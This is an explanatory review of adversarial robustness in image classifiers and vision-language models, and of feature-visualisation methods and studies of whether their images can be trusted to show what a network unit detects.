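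Further gains appear to require far more computation. In the team's formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating across so many orders of magnitude is risky, and the estimate assumes the same training method and type of network. Simply scaling up this method is probably impractical, but a different method might still pass 90%.

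Larger general-purpose vision models are also harder to fool with visible distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on images with coloured masks, blur, noise, inserted objects and changes of artistic style. Attack success fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. These two figures overlap because the larger models tended to be trained on more data. The attacks didn't use the networks' gradients or limit the size of the change, so the results provide little evidence about the small, calculated perturbations that adversarial training targets.

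### Images that people also get wrong

Some of the remaining errors may be on images that people can't recognise either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they recognised about 64% of them, around 25 percentage points fewer than for the unaltered versions. If they had recognised every attacked image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

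The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true class, although the standard test assumes it does. The true class is especially likely to change when the target is a robust network, because changing the network's answer often requires a meaningful change to the picture. But invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. The other 1,902 misclassified images, 19% of the test set, still showed the right object clearly enough for at least some of the judges to recognise it.

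The figure for people is also too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The judges all worked on the study. The attack targeted the network, so the test doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed for them. The match between their 90% and the limit in the scaling formula could be a coincidence.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that doesn't need adversarial training. They made four versions of each CIFAR image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarged them to the same size, and added random noise, shifts and colour changes. They then trained one network to classify all four together.

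They also trained a simple classifier on each hidden layer. Attacks on the final answer barely affected the classifiers on earlier layers, which fits what Sabour and colleagues found for label attacks. Combining the classifiers' answers should therefore force an attacker to fool many of them at once.

Averaging the scores would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest. The combining rule, CrossMax, prevents this in three steps:

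1. From each classifier's scores, subtract its own highest score.
2. From the results for each class, subtract the highest value that any classifier gave that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest value across the layers, or the median when combining separate networks.

Suppose three networks give "dog" and "car" scores of (0, 20), (5, 2) and (4, 2). The averages are 3 and 8, so "car" wins because of the first network. The first step gives (−20, 0), (0, −3) and (0, −2), and the second changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

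Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such ensembles and reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, above the records of the time (73.71% and 42.67%). The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test images, so their standard error is about four points.

The defence had features that often cause gradient masking, including randomness and a rule that ignores most of the scores. Its designers thought masking very unlikely, partly because of tests with different versions of the rule. Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues disagreed. Their paper *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) first reported an attack that reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

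That attack mistakenly applied its limit of 8/255 per pixel value to the change from the previous round's result instead of the change from the original image. Because it ran for up to 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the error, which Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged in December 2024.

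In tests on 100 images per dataset, the corrected attack still lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort objected that the attackers had used a weak demonstration model. When he attacked a stronger version himself, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%, though he called this result preliminary. That is still well below the best adversarially trained model's 44.78%, and a better attack could lower it further. The ensemble gives some protection, but the original claim that it beats adversarial training hasn't held up.

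Fort also argued that some successful attacks on the ensemble should not count as failures. At a lecture, he showed the audience attacked images of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the attacker's labels, "road" and "mountain". Two selected images are weak evidence, but they fit what Bartoldson and colleagues found with a larger set.

### Vision-language models and longer reasoning

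Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, were still vulnerable in 2025. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested several on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool other networks. The attacker had no access to the models in the table, so an attack designed against them directly could be stronger. Each model answered once immediately and once after reasoning in words. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels, and the two larger models chose from 1,000.

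| Model | Adversarial training | Clean: immediate | Clean: after reasoning | Attacked: immediate | Attacked: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, image encoder only | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
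| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models lost more than half of their accuracy, so size alone did not protect them. Extensive adversarial training removed the effect of these borrowed attacks on the much smaller LLaVA, though its accuracy on unaltered images was lower. None of these tests covers a model released in 2026, so they can't show whether the newest systems are as easy to fool.

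McDonald and colleagues argue that extra computation at test time helps mainly when a model is already somewhat robust, because reasoning can't overcome a perturbation if the image encoder has lost the relevant information. The table supports this only weakly. Reasoning improved accuracy on attacked images by 6.5 points for the ordinary LLaVA and by 9.5 and 11 points for the robust versions. With 200 images, the team counted only the two larger gains as statistically significant.

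Direct attacks gave clearer results. The team told the models to trust a text description if it conflicted with the picture, and repeated this instruction to make them process it more. At a very large budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the most robust LLaVA from 25 to 63, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary LLaVA. This slows an attack, but an attacker who runs enough steps can still succeed.

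Models trained to reason at length show a similar pattern. The attacks in Attack-Bard fooled OpenAI's o1 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time when it used the most reasoning tested. InternVL 3.5, an openly available reasoning model, gained little from thousands of extra words of reasoning until researchers adversarially trained its image encoder.

Defences can also use the extra computation to alter the image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* describes a defence that adds its own perturbation of up to 4/255, chosen to push CLIP's embedding away from that of the attacked image. It needs no training and can be combined with adversarial training. But attackers have got past earlier test-time defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

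## Why does maximising a unit's activation produce noise?

Feature visualisation optimises an image to show what a unit detects. It relies on being able to control a network's activations by changing the image, which defences against adversarial examples try to prevent. The simplest form of feature visualisation, activation maximisation, dates from 2009. On its own, it usually produces coloured static that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person.

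### The same search as an attack

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Choose a unit, and write a(x) for its activation on an image x.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and calculate the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixel values.
4. Move the image a small step along the gradient: x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η∇ₓa(x⁽ᵗ⁾), where η sets the step size.
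5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps have passed.

The method is meant to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. An optimised image should contain only things that raise the activation.

The unit can be a single neuron, a channel or the logit of a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), whose article *Feature Visualization* made the method popular, mostly used channels. For classes, they preferred logits to probabilities, because a search can raise one class's probability just by making the others less likely. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala", a similar-looking antelope, as well.

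Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use gradient ascent both to visualise units and to carry out targeted attacks. The two tasks differ mainly in their constraints:

| | Targeted attack | Feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the score of a chosen wrong class | Raise the activation of a chosen unit |
| Start | A photograph | Random noise |
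| Limit on change | At most ε per pixel value | Usually none |
| Image prior | Usually none, since the photograph already looks natural | One or more |

Without an image prior, the right-hand column describes a search for fooling images, the unrecognisable pictures that networks classify with high confidence.

### Where the noise comes from

The static consists mostly of high frequencies, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Photographs contain mainly low frequencies, such as broad areas of light and colour.

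Most possible changes to an image are high-frequency, meaning they alter fine detail. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values per colour. An image enlarged to that size from 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 independent values per colour, less than 2% of the total, and the other 98% describe finer detail. A gradient spread evenly over all possible patterns would therefore change mostly fine detail. Training does little to prevent this. Photographs contain little strong fine detail, so a network can be very sensitive to it without losing accuracy, much as in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries.

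The network's design also adds patterns to the gradient. Olah and colleagues point to strided convolutions, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, and to pooling, which summarises each small block of activations as one number. A filter that covers three pixels in a row, has weights of 1 and moves two pixels at a time reads pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each count towards two outputs, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 count towards only one. The gradient of the summed outputs therefore alternates between 2 and 1, even though the filter weights its three inputs equally. In two dimensions, the gradient is a grid of 4s, 2s and 1s. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, passes the whole gradient to that value and none to the others.

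Zhu and Cangelosi saw a similar grid when they attacked a vision transformer, and much less of one when they attacked a ResNet. They suggest that the grid may appear because the transformer divides the image into patches. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attack on the transformer had a budget five times as large.

Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise. They found that a long search tends to reveal some of what the unit detects, but that high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

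### Penalties and random transformations

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximise

a(x) − λR(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues interpret such penalties as assumptions about which images are probable. Plain activation maximisation then amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely, so static is as acceptable as a photograph. A penalty on the squared pixel values, measured from the average image, amounts to assuming that they follow a bell curve around that average. It rules out extreme colours but not fine patterns.

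Frequency penalties target the fine patterns. One of them, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both suppress static, but also sharp edges, which many units may detect. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths an image while preserving its edges.

Another approach is to shift, rescale and rotate the image at random before each step, which rules out patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rescaled them by up to 5% and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. Suppose a unit adds up pixels with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. Stripes that match these weights raise its activation, but after a shift of one pixel they lower it by the same amount, so the gain cancels out over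 many random shifts. Moving a broad patch of colour by one pixel changes a unit's activation much less.

Researchers often combine these methods. *SALVE* (2025), for example, penalises total variation and large pixel values, and applies random shifts, scaling and rotation, when visualising the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

None of these methods ensures that the picture makes sense as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues show images for "bell pepper" with pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. Either the network had learned only the parts, or adding another shiny green patch was an easier way to raise the activation than drawing a whole pepper.

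### Changing the parameters instead of the objective

A third approach keeps the unit and the objective the same but changes which numbers the optimiser adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to stripes one pixel wide. The optimiser can adjust the strengths of these waves, called Fourier parameters, instead of the pixel values.

Suppose an image is the sum of a high-frequency wave of strength a and a low-frequency wave of strength b, where a and b both start at 0, and the unit's activation is 3a + b. The gradient is (3, 1), so each step of plain gradient ascent with step size η adds 3η to a and η to b, and the high-frequency wave grows three times as fast as the low-frequency one.

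Suppose we now write a = 0.1u and the optimiser adjusts u and b. The activation is 0.3u + b, and its gradient is (0.3, 1). A step adds η to b and 0.3η to u, which adds only 0.03η to a. The step in a is now 0.03 times the step in b, although the unit responds to every image exactly as before. The factor of 0.1 counts twice, once in the gradient for u and once when u is converted back to a.

If neither strength can exceed 1, the two searches look very different at the moment when one wave reaches its limit:

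| Parameters | Step in a | Step in b | (a, b) when the first wave reaches 1 | Activation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3η | η | (1, 0.33) | 3.33 |
| u and b, with a = 0.1u | 0.03η | η | (0.03, 1) | 1.09 |

The best image is (1, 1) in both cases, with an activation of 4, and both searches reach it if they run long enough. In the second search, the fine wave takes about 33 times as many steps as the coarse one. Rescaling therefore changes the result if the search stops early. In a real network, whose activation has many peaks, rescaling can also lead the search to a different peak.

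Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy in ordinary images. The strength of a wave in a photograph is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a wave ten times as fine gets the factor of 0.1 from the example. They also adjusted the colours, which are strongly correlated in photographs. The images improved and formed sooner, but the team could not tell whether the new parameters only sped up the search or led it to different peaks. Plain ascent was still improving after very long runs, which suggests it was only slow.

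### Fixing the frequencies

Fourier parameters slow the growth of fine waves but don't stop it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that these parameters failed on modern networks, however many random transformations the team added. For a vision transformer, the resulting images had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The team saw no such excess in images made for older networks such as VGG.

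The MACO method fixes the strength of every wave in the image at its average in ImageNet photographs. The optimiser can change only each wave's phase, which determines where its peaks fall. This rules out any image with an unusual mix of frequencies. The optimiser can still produce recognisable shapes, because people rely more on phase than on strength to recognise objects. MACO also uses random crops and a little noise.

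The table shows how these choices affected the target class's score in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. It also gives the distance between the optimised images and real photographs of the class, based on the network's hidden activations. Lower distances mean more natural images.

| Method | Distance from real photographs | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameters with random transformations | 673.3 | 3.22 |
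| Fourier parameters alone | 735.9 | 12.4 |
| MACO with crops and noise | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| MACO alone | 707.3 | 11.7 |

For both methods, removing the random changes more than doubled the score but made the images less natural. Images that activate the unit less can therefore be easier for people to read.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses MACO to visualise what the neurons behind a prediction encode. But MACO can be too strict. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph, as an attack does, and strengthens whatever a chosen unit responds to. With InceptionV1, both Fourier parameters and MACO changed the images in visible, meaningful ways, but MACO's images were slightly noisier and had less contrast.

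### Learned generators

The strongest priors come from a second network trained to generate images. In a method from 2016 that Nguyen and colleagues review, a generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search changes h to maximise a(G(h)), so it can find only images that G can produce. This rules out most static and gives far more coherent pictures, with natural colours and whole objects.

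The generator also supplies details that the unit may ignore. Suppose a unit responds only to the colour orange. A generator trained on photographs might draw a basketball with black lines, on a wooden floor. The picture would activate the unit, but we would learn nothing about the unit from the lines or the floor.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed, while developing their multi-resolution ensemble, that attacks look meaningful to people if the optimiser builds the perturbation as a sum of images at several resolutions. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, turned this into a way of drawing pictures with CLIP, which nobody had trained to generate images. They write the image as

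I = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄),

where Pᵣ is a picture of r by r pixels enlarged to 224 by 224. The search adjusts all the components at once to bring the image's embedding closer to that of a text, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". It takes only 100 steps. At each step, it averages over 32 copies of the image with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise.

In the published comparison, optimising the pixels directly gives static. Adding the random changes and using three CLIP models gives some structure but no coherent scene. Also adding the multi-resolution components gives a recognisable picture, with a mix of frequencies like that of a photograph. Using three models instead of one improved the pictures only slightly, and one was enough. The same encoder can therefore yield noise or a landscape, depending on how the search represents the image.

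The components greatly change the speed of the search, as in the example with a and b, but static is still possible because P₂₂₄ alone can produce almost any image. The single pixel of P₁ affects all 50,176 pixels of the final image, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If every pixel has the same gradient, one step changes P₁ about 50,000 times as much as it changes a pixel of P₂₂₄. If the gradients instead form a fine checkerboard, the positive and negative values cancel in P₁, and only the finest components grow.

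This explains why broad shapes appear first, but not why they form a convincing volcano. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge they have no complete theory. Their only evidence is example pictures, and they report no success rate or test with viewers. The quality of the pictures varied between runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

The prompts also shaped the results. The search tended to produce pictures with the content of the prompt written in them, so Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight. This made the pictures look better, but it hid the fact that CLIP responds to written text.

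### Matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real images, instead of maximising one activation. The real images are either 50 photographs of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most.

To compare distributions, VITAL sorts the values in each channel. Suppose a channel has the values (5, 0, 2) at three positions in the new image, and the sorted values in the real images average 1, 3 and 4. The largest value should move to 4, the smallest to 1 and the middle one to 3, so the target is (4, 1, 3). High values can occur at any position, but the channel can't be highly active everywhere unless it is in real images too, which discourages the endless repetition of one part. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated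 contribution to the unit, to leave out things like the grass behind an animal.

The team tested the methods on ResNet-50, with three images for each ImageNet class and a separate test on 90 hidden units:

| Method | ResNet-50 gives the target class | CLIP gives the target class | Image activates a hidden unit more than one of its top 50 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameters | 21.3% | 6.7% | 31% |
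| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 26% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 56% |

CLIP recognised 69.1% of real photographs, so VITAL's images came close to the rate for real ones. The low figures in the first column are surprising, because the other two methods optimised their images to raise the target class's score, and an attacker with no image prior can usually get an image classified as any class. In the last column, 50% would mean that the images activated the unit about as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. The methods designed to maximise activation fell short of this, perhaps because their priors limited the activation.

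In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also received many more high ratings than the other methods' pictures for how well they matched a class name or a set of reference images. When people described the pictures in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct class.

These tests favour VITAL in one respect, because the method is given real photographs of the class it is meant to depict. A picture built to share the statistics of 50 dog photographs should look like a dog, even if the network relies on only part of the dog. For the mushroom class "agaric", weighting the activations by their contribution to the class score produced a picture of mainly the cap. Without the weighting, the picture showed more of the mushroom and was easier to understand. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network's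 reasoning.

### Does the picture show the unit or the prior?

The image is unreadable without a prior, but adding one means that the image partly reflects the prior. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), for example, uses Fourier parameters and penalises bright pixels to encourage dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of its pictures is not evidence about the feature. A prior can also hide what a researcher is looking for. Fel and colleagues point out that an image may need an unnatural mix of frequencies to show that a network relies on a misleading pattern.

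Defenders of priors can reply that a prior only selects among images the unit responds to. Many images, some static and some recognisable, produce nearly the same activation, and there is no reason to regard the static as the true picture of what the unit detects. Researchers can also run the finished image through the network to check that it activates the unit.

Some visualisations show things that the prior could not have supplied. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier to detect cars from ResNet-50's activations, then visualised the direction it had learned. The picture contained road and vegetation. Their prior consisted of random transformations such as rotation, scaling and cropping, which can't add a road to an image. The team also trained a second classifier on pictures without cars that the first had mistaken for cars. When they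 removed the part of the first classifier's direction that it shared with the second's, the roads and plants became much fainter.

Even a learned generator can pass such a test. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. Visualisations of this network had the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from normal photographs. In another case, a search for images that a captioning system would describe as a bird on a branch produced branches with no birds. The system gave the same caption to a real photograph after the researchers edited out the bird.

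The reply is strongest for random transformations and changes of parameters, which contain no pictures of objects. It is weaker for generators and for VITAL, whose images can include realistic details that have little effect on the unit. Even when the unit responds strongly to the finished image, the prior has influenced which of many possible images is shown, and that image may be a poor guide to how the unit behaves on photographs. The unit also responds to the static that the prior hides. Robust networks produce less static, so they depend less on a prior to hide it.

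## Can an optimised image be trusted to show what a unit detects?

Researchers who use feature visualisation to name a unit usually reason that if an optimised image strongly activates the unit and shows a dog's head, the unit detects dogs' heads. Both premises are easy to check, but the conclusion follows only if the dog's head causes the activation, dogs' heads in photographs also activate the unit, and most other things don't.

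High activation alone is weak evidence that an optimised image shows what a unit detects. A feature adversary is an image that looks like one photograph but produces nearly the same hidden activations as another, so the most obvious thing in an image may have nothing to do with how a unit responds to it.

An optimised image is better evidence than a feature adversary in one respect, because the search creates its visible content instead of starting with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that this establishes a causal link between the picture and the activation. It is a good reason to think that the visible pattern, apart from details that come from the image prior, raises the activation, but it doesn't tell us by how much. Suppose an optimised image gives a unit an activation of 40, and slightly blurring the image lowers this to 10. Most of the activation then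 depended on fine detail, so a broad shape, such as a dog's head, can't account for it. The fine detail might be fur, which a person can see, or a pattern that nobody would notice.

### Comparing visualisations with photographs inside the network

If a picture made for the "cat" unit shows what that unit responds to in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, such as units for fur or paws. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1. They studied the last layer, where each unit stands for one class and the right answer is therefore known:

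1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualisations of each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Collect photographs of these classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. For pairs of images, calculate the rank correlation between their activations in each layer. It is 1 if sorting the activations from weakest to strongest gives the same order for both images, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
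4. Rescale the result so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes.

For example, if the correlation is 0.30 for two cats, 0.10 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.12 for a cat and a "cat" visualisation, the visualisation scores (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. Inside the layers of those first two thirds, a "cat" visualisation was about as unlike a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

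They also used photographs from two other collections to test whether the visualisations scored badly just because they look unlike the training images. One collection, NINCO, contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In most layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than an ImageNet photograph and a visualisation of its class. An ordinary change of subject therefore can't explain the result, though visualisations may differ far more from the training images than NINCO photographs do.

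The conclusion is broader than the evidence. Early layers respond to features such as edges and colours, so they will respond differently to a photograph and to a picture with odd colours and repeated parts, even if the picture shows the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and put more weight on the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. But their scale doesn't show how large the differences are. They left out layers in which the two baselines were less than 0.01 apart, but among the remaining layers, one with a gap of 0.02 counts as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

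The test also covers only one network, ten classes and one visualisation method, from 2017. MACO and VITAL might score differently, as might the method proposed in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which criticises hand-designed priors for introducing outside biases. Even a high score would not prove that a method's images can be trusted. VITAL could do well by design, because it imitates the activations of real images. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a field could pass the test and still suggest that the unit detects cows.

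### Two units with the same visualisation

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualisation could reveal if the search worked perfectly. If a user knew which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activation values, could they predict the unit's activation for any other image?

In the simplest case, an image is a single pixel with a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The proof uses two units, A and B. Unit A's activation is 0 up to x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. Unit B's activation rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there.

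| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither function ever decreases, so a white pixel gives both units their highest activation and a black pixel gives both their lowest. The two units can therefore have identical visualisations. For a grey pixel with x = 0.5, however, one activation is 0 and the other is 1, so any single prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units. The user could do just as well by predicting 0.5 for every pixel.

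The flat parts of the functions aren't essential. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both rise all the way from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.5 their values are about 0.001 and 0.999.

The theorem generalises this example. For any rule that turns visualisations into predictions, and any unit whose activation varies, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong, on some image, by at least half the range between the lowest and highest activation. This holds for neural networks because a large enough ReLU network can calculate any function made of straight pieces, such as those of units A and B. The user can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest. Knowing that the function is convex only reduces the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter. A known limit on how steeply the activation can change does help, if it is low enough.

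Two units can have the same optimised image but respond differently to other images, even if each only computes a weighted sum of pixels. With two pixels, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. But if only the first pixel is white, the sums are 0.9 and 0.1. The optimised image shows the sign of each weight but not its size, as does a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method.

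Geirhos and colleagues showed in addition that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations no longer reflect how it behaves on photographs.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. It describes the worst case, and a prediction that fails for one image may be right for most others. It also gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images, since Geirhos and colleagues say the proof extends to the top images from a dataset. The same five photographs can activate two units most strongly even if the units respond differently to every other image.

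In practice, it matters which functions training tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often this happens. They tested a related prediction, that people should find units with simpler behaviour easier to interpret. They started from photographs that strongly activated a unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction as they optimised the image further. Across 84 units, people's predictions tended to be better when the gradient turned less at the very start (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship. They call this evidence preliminary.

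### Can people predict a unit's response?

Experiments with people have tested visualisations of units in trained networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the first. As a guide, they also saw reference images for the channel, which were either visualisations or other photographs that activated it very strongly or very weakly.

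| Reference images shown | Correct with visualisations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment, 10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only (second experiment) | about 65% | 73% |

People who saw no reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The visualisations therefore contained useful information, but the photographs contained more. People were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Results did not differ significantly between channels picked for their particularly clear visualisations and channels chosen at random, so they don't suggest that published examples greatly overstate how useful typical visualisations are.

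The test may favour photographs, because matching them to other photographs may be easier than matching them to strange synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images, and that the test should reflect this. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but participants can predict correctly without knowing what the unit detects. If a unit detects birds and every bird in the photographs sits on a branch, a participant who thinks the unit detects branches will still answer correctly.

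Optimised images are meant to show whether a unit detects, for example, a bird or the branch it sits on. But a follow-up study from 2021, which Geirhos and colleagues quote, found no evidence that these images gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simple alternatives did.

The success rates show that many real units are not like the worst cases in the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because the theorem allows people to make correct predictions for some units as long as they make wrong ones for others with the same visualisation. They also point out that users have no known way to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. This is a good reason to check each unit, but units that would fool people may be rare in trained networks.

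Larger and newer networks have not made the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with crowd workers on nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. Photographs helped people more than visualisations did for every network, including an adversarially trained one. People answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs. Their accuracy with visualisations tended to be lower for networks that classify images more accurately.

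Part of that decline may come from the visualisation method, which researchers had developed mainly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the pressure for variety for each network, but they could not revisit every design choice. The scores therefore depend on both the unit and the method, so a low score doesn't prove that a unit has no describable meaning.

For two of the networks, the team also tried a harder version of the task, replacing the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were visualisations, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs. The less extreme photographs still activate the unit more than nearly all others do, so a visualisation that helps people recognise only the very strongest examples reveals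 little about how the unit usually behaves.

### When other evidence agrees

The researchers who popularised feature visualisation did not claim that it was enough on its own. *Feature Visualization* describes a case in which the first reading was wrong. An optimised image for one unit in Inception-V1 showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The team then optimised several images at once, adding a diversity term to the objective to make them differ from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

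The diversity term has its own drawback, because pushing images to differ can add unrelated things to them, including eyes. Here, the photographs made the second reading convincing, because the spoon photograph shows fur-like texture but no dog.

The most thorough defence of a single interpretation concerns ten units in an early layer of Inception-V1 that seem to detect curves, each in a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, began with visualisations, which showed curves every time, even with a diversity term. They then tested one of the units, 3b:379, in several other ways:

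- They looked at photographs from the whole range of activations. The strongest activations came from curves in the expected orientation and weaker ones from imperfect curves. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves in other orientations.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. His labels matched the unit's activations well.
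- They rotated photographs that activated a unit. As its response faded, the unit for the next orientation began to respond.
- They drew artificial curves. The best of these raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, while drawings with sharp angles had less effect.

Other evidence comes from the network's weights. According to *Zoom In*, earlier curve detectors excite a later one through positive weights arranged along a curve, and the later detector feeds other units, including circle and spiral detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to detect curves. Its units responded to drawn curves of a range of sizes and orientations much as the original network's curve detectors do.

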